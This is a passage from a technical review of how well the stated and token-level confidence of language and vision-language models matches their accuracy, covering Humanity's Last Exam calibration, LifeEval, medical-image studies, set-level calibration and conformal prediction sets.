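| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 95 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Leaderboard, third place, autumn 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
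| Leaderboard, second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Leaderboard, first place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Much of the fall in calibration error since 2025 comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 17 points and calibration error fell by 16, which suggests that stated confidence hardly changed. The entries in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, but differences in stated confidence give one a calibration error of 20 and the other 51, close to what the latter would get by claiming certainty every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place with 46.1%, has no calibration error listed.

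Only 14% of the questions need an image, so the calibration errors mostly describe text, which greatly limits their use for assessing multimodal models. A separate leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, covers the other 86%, so one can estimate a model's accuracy on the image questions by subtraction. A model with 50% accuracy overall and 52% on text would have about 38% on images. The estimate is fragile, because a one-point error in the text score moves the image score by six points. Calibration error cannot be split this way, because text and image answers with similar confidence fall into the same groups.

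### Comparison with random numbers

OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on the exam than the company's earlier models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, asked whether its confidence was really more accurate. They kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random numbers |
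|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

Three of the models did far worse than random numbers, and o3 did about the same as random numbers. o3's confidence scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100, and its accuracy was much the same whether it stated high or low confidence. Han and colleagues conclude that o3 had a lower error than the other models mainly because it stated lower confidence, which reduces the error of any model that is usually wrong.

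The random baseline changes with accuracy. Random numbers average 50% and have a variance of 1/12, so on a large test their RMS error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-a\right)^2}$$

The formula gives its smallest error, 29 points, when accuracy is 50%. It gives 41 for o3 and 51 for o1, higher than the reported 36 and 45. The reported errors for the models' own confidence also look slightly too low. o1's mean confidence and its accuracy differ by 85 points, so its calibration error should be at least 85, but the reported figure is 83. Perhaps the code leaves some answers out. The same code produced both columns, so they can still be compared, but a difference of two or three points means little.

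By the formula, random confidence values would give the ten most accurate entries on the current leaderboard calibration errors between 29 and 32. Nine of these entries have a published calibration error, and only the second-placed entry, at 20, is below the random baseline. The top entry, at 39, is well above it. An error of 20 doesn't prove that a model's confidence is useful, because at these levels of accuracy, writing "50%" after every answer would give an error of about 4 or 5. A Brier score would show whether the second-placed model's confidence is informative or just moderate. Random values have an expected Brier score of 0.33 at any accuracy, and always writing "50%" gives 0.25.

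Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems that all of them nearly always solve. o1 stated an average confidence of 100% and had an error of 4. o3 was underconfident, getting 96.7% of the problems right but stating an average confidence of 84%, and its error was 24. That average was still much higher than the 55% it stated on the exam, so its confidence varied somewhat with difficulty between the tests, though little within the exam.

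The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its calibration error on GSM8k fell from 24 to 9 because it stopped giving scores below 50%, though it did not write the explanation. A calibration error therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

### How choosing hard questions creates overconfidence

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. The organisers rejected an exact-answer question if any model answered it correctly, and a multiple-choice question if the models did better than chance on average. This filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

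Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions. It states 90% confidence on half of them and gets 450 right, and it states 30% on the other half and gets 150 right. The organisers remove the 600 questions it got right. Of the 400 that remain, the model stated 90% confidence on 50 and 30% on 350, an average of 37.5%. If the model repeats its answers, its accuracy on these questions is zero, so it is overconfident by 37.5 points even though it was calibrated on the original 1,000.

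This depends on the model repeating its errors. The models available at launch got less than 10% right, so most of their errors were probably repeatable. If every miss had instead been bad luck in sampling, and the model's confidence on each question had equalled its success probability $p$, a second attempt at the 400 questions would have succeeded 37.5% of the time and the model would have looked calibrated again.

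The filter is unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence at launch. Contributors logged about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. On the exam, o1's mean confidence was 93%. A calibrated model with that confidence is wrong about once in 14 answers, so it would need about 186,000 attempts to miss 13,000 questions. If o1 was one of the filter models, it was probably overconfident on the original submissions as well. The main alternative explanation is that expert reviewers, who helped to cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500, happened to keep those on which o1 was most confident.

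Models released after the questions were public give a cleaner test because they were not used in the filtering. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still had calibration errors of 75, 72 and 50. The filtering may have raised these errors somewhat, because different models often make the same mistakes, as the previous section described. However, developers had access to the questions by then, which could have raised accuracy and lowered the errors.

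The problem may return for current models. According to Scale Labs, the Center for AI Safety released a revised version of the exam in September 2026 that replaces some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" questions are those that current models tend to answer correctly, the revision filters the questions a second time. Anyone who asks similar questions will face the overconfidence found on such a test, but the test does not measure how overconfident the model is in general.

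### Eleven models on easy and hard tests

Tests not filtered against the models avoid this objection. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of text-only questions. For multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned step by step and then gave a probability for every option. The option with the highest probability counted as its answer.

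Across all the tests, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but the direction of the gap differed between tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and when judging whether someone else's answer was true or invented. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which they found easy. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the only exception. A study with more easy tests would have found less overconfidence, so the 9-point gap depends partly on the choice of tests.

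The logic puzzle results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues discarded any question to which at least one model gave no readable answer. If harder puzzles caused more of these failures, the remaining ones are easier than the full set, and the study may understate overconfidence on logic puzzles.

### LifeEval

A law test and science trivia differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, for example a man who has reached 80, and predicts the person's age at death. It also gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

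US life tables give the true probability. They list the chance $q_i$ that a person who has reached age $i$ dies at that age. Multiplying the chances of surviving each earlier year gives $S_i$, the chance of reaching age $i$ from the minimum age. For a guess of $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, the probability of being right is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Suppose a person aged 90 has a 20% chance of dying in each year of age (an invented figure). A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers deaths at 90, 91 and 92, which have probabilities of 20%, 16% and 12.8%, so the model should state a confidence of about 49%. The score is a probability rather than a right-or-wrong grade, so luck in individual outcomes does not affect it. This scoring rule was a change from the registered plan.

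With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones is called the *hard-easy effect*, and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s.

The models behind these averages differ widely. The slope in the table below measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. It is near 0 if confidence falls as much as the true probability does, and near 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty.

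| Model | Mean confidence | True probability | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 26.7 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 8.5 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 6.3 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 3.1 | 0.05 |

The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. The models in the two groups also differ in size and age, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

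Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 2.5 on LifeEval and 72 on Humanity's Last Exam. One likely reason is that a model can judge how hard a LifeEval question is from the question itself. If it knows roughly how lifespans vary, it can work out that a one-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one. It can't work out from an exam question on bird anatomy that the fact it remembers is wrong. A model may therefore be well calibrated on LifeEval because it can calculate probabilities, without being able to recognise its own errors. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the task is unusual and that models may have seen the life tables in training.

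### Is the hard-easy effect a statistical artefact?

A model can show the hard-easy effect without being generally overconfident. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Psychologists such as Erev and colleagues (1994) developed this explanation for people.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on half the questions and an 80% chance on the rest. For each kind of question, it states the correct chance as its confidence three times out of four and the other figure the rest of the time. Its mean confidence is then 35% on the hard questions, which is 15 points too high, and 65% on the easy ones, which is 15 points too low. Over all the questions, both confidence and accuracy average 50%. These errors pull mean confidence towards the middle, so a set of hard questions will show overconfidence and a set of easy ones will show underconfidence.

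Part of the effect can also come from how researchers define difficulty. If they call a question hard because the model got it wrong, they select its unlucky or mistaken answers, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. LifeEval rules this out because it bases difficulty on life tables rather than on the model's answers.

Balanced noise does not fully explain the LifeEval results. It would leave mean confidence equal to mean accuracy, but across the 11 models confidence averaged about 61% and the true probability about 53%. It also does not fit Claude Haiku 3, whose slope of 1.00 suggests that it gave much the same confidence whatever the margin. Even if the effect is an artefact, stated confidence is no safer to use, because in the example with noise only 65% of the answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right.

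### Token and stated confidence on images

The same pattern appears on image questions. Dang and colleagues compared token confidence with stated confidence for seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the range across the models on two of the benchmarks, MMBench and the harder MMStar. The accuracies come from the precision-recall figures in the same results.

| | MMBench | MMStar |
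|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 90% | 44% to 65% |
| Calibration error, token confidence | 4 to 13 | 12 to 44 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 6 to 38 | 19 to 47 |
| AUROC, token confidence | 86% to 91% | 61% to 74% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 46% to 78% | 44% to 64% |

Stated confidence and token confidence were both less reliable on the harder benchmark. On MMStar, stated confidence had lower calibration error than token confidence for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but higher error for the five open models. Token confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for every model on both benchmarks.

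This advantage may not extend to models that reason before answering. Dang and colleagues asked for a single option letter. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of the final "C" mostly reflects that sentence. In the three models where they could compare this probability with stated confidence, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

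High calibration error on images can come from underconfidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 38 on MMBench, where the model got about 88% right. Overconfidence could add at most 12 points, so most of the error must come from underconfidence. One possible cause is the rule of recording a confidence of 50 when a reply contains no number. At 88% accuracy, each missing number counts as 38 points of underconfidence.

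Some of the other results look wrong. GPT-4o has a calibration error of 55 for token confidence on AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the task's difficulty, but the precision-recall figures imply that GPT-4o got only about 21% right, while the much smaller MiniCPM-V 2.6 got 79%. A mismatch between option labels and answers would explain this better than poor calibration. On MMMU-Pro, the hardest of the six benchmarks, the figures imply that InternVL2.5-4B got 54% right and its larger successor got 29%, which is also suspicious.

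Since the two scores often disagree, Dang and colleagues propose combining them. Their method uses five inputs for each answer: the token confidence, the stated confidence, a score for how closely these two match, the gap between the two most likely options, and how concentrated the token probabilities are. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the inputs into one probability. Its weights cannot be negative, so raising an input never lowers the result. A final shift makes mean confidence equal to accuracy without changing the order of the answers.

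This method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MMStar to 7.7, from 28.4 for token confidence and 21.7 for stated confidence. It did little to improve ranking. GPT-4o's AUROC was 72.9%, compared with 74.0% for token confidence alone, and the change for other models ranged from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.5. The comparison also favours the new method because it learns from labelled questions, while the two original scores are raw. Fitting token confidence in the same way would be a fairer comparison and might achieve most of the improvement. The matching score is also high when both kinds of confidence are low, so it can raise the estimate even when both indicate that an answer is doubtful.

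### Medical images

In medicine, a doctor might act on a confident wrong answer. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested four small open models on 1,179 closed-ended questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. They compared a plain request for a confidence score with three alternatives. One warned the model that it would be punished for a confident wrong answer. Another, the top-k prompt, asked for several guesses with a probability for each. The last was their own method, which challenges the model's answer and passes the exchange to a second language model, Llama 3 8B, for a revised score. The table gives average calibration error, with AUROC in brackets:

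| Model | Plain request | Top-k prompt | Challenge and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 44 (49%) | 43 (50%) | 26 (55%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33 (56%) | 33 (52%) | 18 (57%) |
| Molmo | 28 (52%) | 40 (47%) | 20 (55%) |
| MedVLM-R1 | 26 (50%) | 20 (61%) | 14 (59%) |

The threat of punishment lowered the error slightly for LLaVA-Med and raised it for the other three models. Du and colleagues' method cut the error by about 40% on average, but its AUROC was between 55% and 59%, only a little better than chance. Llama 3 8B receives only the text, not the scan, so it can detect a weak defence of an answer but cannot check the answer against the image. Most of the reduction in error probably comes from lower scores overall.

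LLaVA-Med had the highest calibration error, which leads Du and colleagues to suggest that training on medical data harms calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest error, so the difference may lie in how the developers trained each one.

With the top-k prompt, LLaVA-Med had an AUROC of 50.00% on all three question collections. This would happen if it gave the same top probability for every question. Du and colleagues used only the highest probability in each list, so their results do not show whether the lists contained the right answer as often as the probabilities implied.

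## Does the answer set contain the truth as often as claimed?

A doctor who reads a model's list of guesses about a scan wants to know how likely the list is to contain the right answer. This requires a confidence for the whole list, which can be compared with how often lists given that confidence contain the right answer.

### The confidence of a set

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a study of language models trained to list several answers at once, use two formulas for the confidence of a set. Let $q_1$ to $q_K$ be the confidences of its $K$ answers. If only one answer can be right, as with the reading on a gauge, the confidences add up:

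$$q_{\text{set}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i$$

If several answers can be right, as when a patient's symptoms fit more than one disease, adding would count some successes twice. Set confidence is then one minus the probability that every answer is wrong:

$$q_{\text{set}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-q_i)$$

Multiplying the answers' chances of being wrong and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is right, but only if the answers are right or wrong independently of each other. For two answers that each have a 50% chance of being right, this gives 75%. If the two are always right or wrong together, the real figure is 50%, and if exactly one of the two is right each time, it is 100%.

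*Set-level calibration error* is ordinary calibration error applied to whole sets, each of which counts as right if it contains a right answer.

Suppose a model gives "2 bar" a confidence of 50%, "3 bar" 30% and "4 bar" 15%. Only one reading can be right, so the confidences add up to 95% for the set. If such sets contain the truth on 60% of questions, the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points. The product formula gives a set confidence of about 70% (1 − 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85), which reduces the gap to 10 points. A published set-level error is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which formula it used.

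Modest calibration errors on single answers can add up to a large error on the set. In this example, the first answer might be right on 35% of questions, the second on 17% and the third on 8%. The answers are then overconfident by 15, 13 and 7 points, an average of about 12, but the set is overconfident by the sum, 35 points.

### Confidences that add up to one

When only one answer can be right, the confidences in a list should total 1 only if the list is certain to include the right answer. Puri and colleagues found that their models' confidences tended to total 1 anyway. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model, to give three different answers with a confidence for each. They rewarded one version only for right answers and the other for accurate confidences as well.

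The clearest test used questions that require facts from two of ten paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. Two versions of the model each gave three answers per question, and for both versions the three included the right one on about 27% of questions. Set-level calibration error was 47 points for the version trained only on correctness and 44 for the other. A calibrated model would have assigned most of the probability to answers not on its list.

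The totals cannot have been one every time, though, because sets with 100% confidence and 27% coverage would have a calibration error of 73 points, more than the paper reports. Calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and coverage, so mean set confidence was at most about 74% for one version and 71% for the other. (This assumes that both results come from the same questions, although the paper gives the dataset slightly different names.) Puri and colleagues noticed the pattern by inspecting the model's output. Their training penalised totals above one on these questions but allowed a total of exactly one. The reward for accurate confidence could have taught the model to give lower totals, but it did not.

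The same training worked much better on medical diagnosis, where several answers can be right. Set-level error there was 2 points with the reward for accurate confidence and 13 without it. On programming tasks, the errors were 26 and 44 points, and the independence assumption may account for part of them. About 46% of the programs from the better-calibrated version were correct. If each had a confidence of 46%, the product formula would give a set of three a confidence of 84%. But all three may rest on the same misunderstanding of the task. If they always succeeded or failed together, only 46% of sets would contain a working program, and the sets would look overconfident even though each program's confidence was accurate.

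### Numerical intervals that are too narrow

When the answer is a number, a model can give a range instead of a list. A range is also a set of answers, and its confidence is the level the user requests. A 99% interval should contain the truth 99 times in 100.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with FermiEval, a benchmark of questions that ask for the rough size of a quantity, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The reference answer is the power of ten, which is 13 for the pennies question. Across several small commercial models, intervals requested at 99% confidence contained the truth only about 65% of the time.

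Asking for more confidence made almost no difference. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth on 500 test questions, along with the results of an alternative method based on token probabilities:

| Requested confidence | Interval the model wrote | Set built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The standard error of each figure in the middle column is about 2 points, so the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. At the 99% level, the model should have missed about 5 of the 500 answers, but it missed about 180.

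Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation called the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has inferred a reasonable probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it in any one attempt. The slice starts at a random place and holds a fixed share $\beta$ of the probability. Because the model treats the slice as the whole distribution, an interval meant to contain $1-\alpha$ of the probability contains only $\beta(1-\alpha)$. With $\beta$ at 0.65, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three requested levels, roughly what GPT-4o-mini achieved.

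The theory also implies a remedy, which is to ask for the interval many times and combine the endpoints. Number the positions in the full distribution from 0 to 1. If the slice starts at position $I$, the lower end of the interval falls at $I+\beta\alpha/2$. Because $I$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $1-\beta$, its $\alpha/2$ quantile is $(1-\beta)\alpha/2$. The $\alpha/2$ quantile of the lower ends is therefore

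$$(1-\beta)\frac{\alpha}{2}+\beta\frac{\alpha}{2} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

This is where the lower end should have been, and the size of the slice cancels out. The same argument works for the upper ends.

Epstein and colleagues offer the theory as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. A model that wrote intervals of about the same width at every requested level would produce the same flat coverage. Taking extreme endpoints from many attempts would widen the intervals under almost any theory, so a resulting improvement would not support this one in particular. In a more interesting test, the researchers asked for a bare integer and kept the most likely values until their token probabilities added up to the requested level. These sets came much closer to their targets, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflected uncertainty that its written intervals left out, but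 they still fell 9 points short at 99%. All the commercial models in the test are now old, and none of the questions used images.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Since the requested level is a poor guide to coverage, one can set the threshold for an answer set using questions with known answers. This is *conformal prediction*. The usual version has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks unlikely. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for the answer. With repeated sampling, one can use one minus the answer's share of the samples.
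2. Collect $n$ calibration questions with known answers, and compute the score of the right answer to each.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up to a whole number. With 99 questions and a 90% target, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

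Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75, so the set keeps any answer that makes up at least 25% of the samples. On the blurred gauge, the set includes "3" (60% of the samples) and the right answer, "2" (30%), but not "4" (10%). On the unusual scale, it contains only the wrong answer, "3", but a 90% target allows for some misses.

The method works because, if the new question is the same kind as the calibration questions, the right answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 99 calibration scores, it can have any rank from 1 to 100. The set includes the right answer when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is poorly calibrated.

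If no scores are tied, coverage will not be far above the target either. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye and Wei, 2025) gives the upper limit as $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is 91% for a 90% target and 99 calibration questions. When the calibration set is very small, the position in step 3 can be larger than $n$, and then only a set of every possible answer meets the guarantee. Avoiding this takes at least 9 calibration questions for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

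Epstein and colleagues used a version of this method to correct the FermiEval intervals. Their score was the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the interval, counted as negative when the truth lay inside. They moved both ends of every interval outwards by the threshold. Coverage came close to the requested level for all the commercial models. The intervals became wider, but GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals improved from 238 to 109 on a measure that penalises both width and misses (lower is better). The correction adds the same width to every interval, so it does not show which questions are hard for the model.

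### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the average over questions. Suppose 80% of a plant's photographs are clear and 20% are blurred. If the answer sets contain the truth for every clear photograph and half of the blurred ones, coverage is 90% overall but only 50% for blurred photographs. Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each kind of input without further assumptions.

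The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions, some of which produce a threshold that is too strict or too loose. For a 90% target, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points when each has 99 questions, and about 1 point when each has 999. An evaluator who finds 88% coverage after calibrating on 99 questions therefore has no reason to suspect a fault.

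The argument about ranks also requires the new question to resemble the calibration questions. This condition is called *exchangeability*, and it means that shuffling all the questions would not change their joint probability. A threshold set on questions about sharp photographs carries no guarantee for questions about blurred ones, because the right answers to those tend to have higher scores.

A set can also meet its target while telling the user almost nothing, since the set of all possible answers always contains the truth. The better the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, the smaller the sets can be. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of their score and found that the average number of answers in a set changed, while coverage hardly changed.

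Small changes to a model can change the conformal set it produces for the same image. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) trained many slightly different copies of a small add-on to an image classifier. An answer with an erratic score sometimes passed the threshold by luck, so the sets differed between copies. They therefore rank each answer by how consistently it comes near the top across copies. This preserves the coverage guarantee and gives smaller sets when the variation helps to identify wrong answers.

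### Set sizes on multiple-choice image questions

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, applied conformal prediction to 16 vision-language models and six multiple-choice datasets, with a target of 90%. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and took the models' probabilities for the option letters. The table gives the range across the 16 models when the score is one minus the option's probability:

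| Dataset | Accuracy | Options in the set | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 53% to 90% | 1.0 to 2.5 | 89% to 94% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 49% to 82% | 1.3 to 3.0 | 89% to 91% |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 32% to 58% | 2.5 to 4.1 | 88% to 94% |
| WorldMedQA-V (medical exams) | 28% to 64% | 2.8 to 4.8 | 90% to 95% |
| MathVision (visual maths) | 17% to 38% | 3.8 to 5.1 | 86% to 93% |
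| MMMU-Pro (harder college questions) | 11% to 34% | 6.8 to 9.2 | 87% to 94% |

Observed coverage was near the target throughout, but some of the sets were almost useless. MMMU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and choosing nine of ten at random gives 90% coverage, so sets of about nine options carry no information about the answer. Even the best model, InternVL3-8B, ruled out only about three options on average.

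Most of the other questions have up to six options, for which random choice would need sets of about 5.4 options. MathVision sets were smaller than this, but the comparison overstates how well the models did, because Azad and colleagues added "I don't know" and "None of them" to some questions to even out the number of options. A model can produce a smaller set by ruling out only these fillers, without eliminating any of the original choices.

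Set size depends heavily on accuracy, so larger models' smaller sets are not enough to support Azad and colleagues' conclusion that these models "know better what they don't know". InternVL3-8B got 90.4% of ScienceQA questions right, so it could reach the coverage target with one option per set even if its confidence were useless for finding errors. It is fairer to compare models with similar accuracy. On MathVision, Gemma 3 12B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 27.7% and 27.4% right. Gemma's sets averaged 5.1 options and Qwen's averaged 4.3, with coverage within a percentage point of each other, so the smaller model's probabilities were more useful for narrowing down the answer.

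The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of model. An alternative score adds up the probabilities of an option and every option ranked above it. On AI2D, it increased InternVL3-8B's average set from 1.3 to 3.6 options and its coverage from 90.4% to 99.6%. With thousands of calibration questions, coverage so far above the target suggests that many scores were tied. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the running total is close to 1 for every option, and rounding can make the totals equal. An overconfident model can therefore produce needlessly large sets. Azad and colleagues also tested a score based on the margin between the two most likely options. The formula in the paper gives every option the same score, so the published results must come from a different calculation.

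The study covers 16 models, all now old, and excludes Claude and Gemini because they didn't provide token probabilities. Its questions are multiple-choice, so the right answer is always among the candidates and a large enough set is certain to contain it.

### Sampled sets have a ceiling

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so the candidates have to come from the model's samples. If no sample contains an acceptable answer, the set won't contain one at any threshold. Coverage therefore can't exceed pass@k, which is the coverage of the set containing all k samples.

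Zheng and Zhu built such sets for questions about photographs from two datasets: TextVQA, where the questions are about text in the picture, and OK-VQA, where they require outside knowledge. For each question, they sampled 24 short answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B at a temperature of 0.7. The samples included an acceptable answer for about 88% of TextVQA questions and 85% of OK-VQA questions. A 90% target therefore could not be met on either dataset, and they aimed for 80% on TextVQA and 75% on OK-VQA.

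These ceilings depend on how the answers are graded. Each question came with answers from ten people. Zheng and Zhu accepted an answer on TextVQA if at least three of them had given it, but on OK-VQA one was enough. A stricter rule on OK-VQA could have lowered its ceiling but not raised it, so the similar figures do not mean that the two collections were equally hard for the model.

Li, Hu and colleagues turned this ceiling into a test that an evaluator can run before choosing a target. One counts the calibration questions for which none of the samples is acceptable. If there are $m$ such questions out of $n$, their procedure for setting the threshold can allow a miss rate no lower than

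$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

The extra 1 accounts for the possibility that the samples also fail the new question. With 12 failures among 99 questions, the lowest possible miss rate is 13%, so the highest target is 87%.

The idea was tested on five text-only models and six sets of questions, with 20 samples per question. Coverage usually fell short of targets above the ceiling, but was close to or higher than targets below it. Drawing more samples raised the ceiling, though each extra sample helped less than the one before. Requiring a closer match to the reference answer lowered the ceiling.

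Filtering the test questions can easily hide the ceiling by accident. Ye and Wei drew 36 samples per question from eight vision-language models on ScienceQA and MMMU, and discarded any question for which no sample was right. With half the remaining questions used for calibration and a target of 80%, average coverage was about 81% on ScienceQA and 82% on MMMU. These figures overstate coverage on the full datasets. If the filter removed 10% of questions, for example, 81% coverage on the rest would be 73% overall. Someone using the model on new questions cannot apply the filter, because it requires knowing the answers.

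*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) deals with the ceiling more openly by letting the set include an extra label that stands for every answer not sampled. A set counts as valid if it contains either the right answer or this label. The method can then meet targets above the ceiling, but a set with the label is only a warning that the right answer may be missing. The paper therefore treats a larger set without the label as more informative than a smaller set with it.

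### Building sets from samples

With short answers, one can count identical replies. Longer answers need grouping by meaning, as with semantic entropy. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) takes the first ungrouped response, adds every other ungrouped response whose meaning is similar enough, and repeats this until each response has a group. It then ranks the groups by their share of the samples. A loose similarity cut-off could merge "2 bar" with "3 bar", while a strict one could split the right answer into several groups that are all too small to meet the threshold.

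Sampling often takes most of the compute, and some questions need more samples than others. Zheng and Zhu's method uses the token probabilities and length of one greedy answer to predict how much additional samples would help, then gives more samples to the questions that should benefit most while keeping the average per question fixed. On TextVQA, the hardest questions for the model got about 1.5 times as many samples as those it always answered correctly. At an average of three samples per question, the method needed 44% fewer samples than fixed sampling to produce sets of the same size, and at an average of five it needed 28% fewer. On OK-VQA, it made the sets 11% to 15% smaller at averages of five to eight samples.

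With three samples per question, fixed sampling missed the 80% coverage target on TextVQA in three of ten random data splits, while the new method met it in all ten. The three misses do not show that fixed sampling broke its guarantee, because a procedure with a true average coverage of exactly 80% would fall below 80% in about half of all splits by chance.

Li, Hu and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty by the average size of the sets, because harder questions tend to need larger ones. But for a single question, a small set can be misleading. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 10 of the model's 70 unanimous answers were wrong. Suppose a threshold keeps every sampled answer, and the truth is always among the varied answers to the other 30 questions. Overall coverage is then 90%, but all 10 misses are in single-answer sets, which look the most certain.

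### Descriptions in free text

A set of alternative answers is of little use when a model must describe a whole image, because each description makes many separate claims. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, instead use conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims. Their system, ConfLVLM, splits a description into claims, scores how well each one fits the image, and deletes those that score below a threshold. For each calibration image, the researchers find the lowest threshold that leaves an acceptable number of errors, then use these values to set the threshold for new images.

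In the strictest version, the target is the share of descriptions in which every remaining claim is correct. This resembles k-of-k reliability more than set coverage, since one false claim is enough to fail a description. Before filtering, 87.8% of the descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, contained an error. Filtering reduced the error rate to 10.0%. (The paper's abstract calls these error rates for claims, but its results describe the first figure as a share of responses, which fits the way the method counts errors.)

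An empty description counts as correct, so the system can always meet its target by returning one. As the target rose, the system deleted more claims and returned empty descriptions more often. The guarantee also depends on GPT-4o, which labelled the claims as right or wrong for both calibration and testing. If GPT-4o accepted a false claim, the measured error rate would be too low.

The choice of score again determined how much of the description the user lost. For LLaVA-1.5, Li, Yan and colleagues compared the model's own token probabilities with scores from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. At the same target, filtering with CLIP scores deleted fewer claims and left fewer descriptions empty. This is odd, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP as its vision encoder. They suspect a weakness in the training that connects the encoder to the language model. For the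 other three models, CLIP's advantage was smaller or absent, perhaps because their longer, more detailed claims were harder to score with CLIP.

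## How training and reasoning raise confidence

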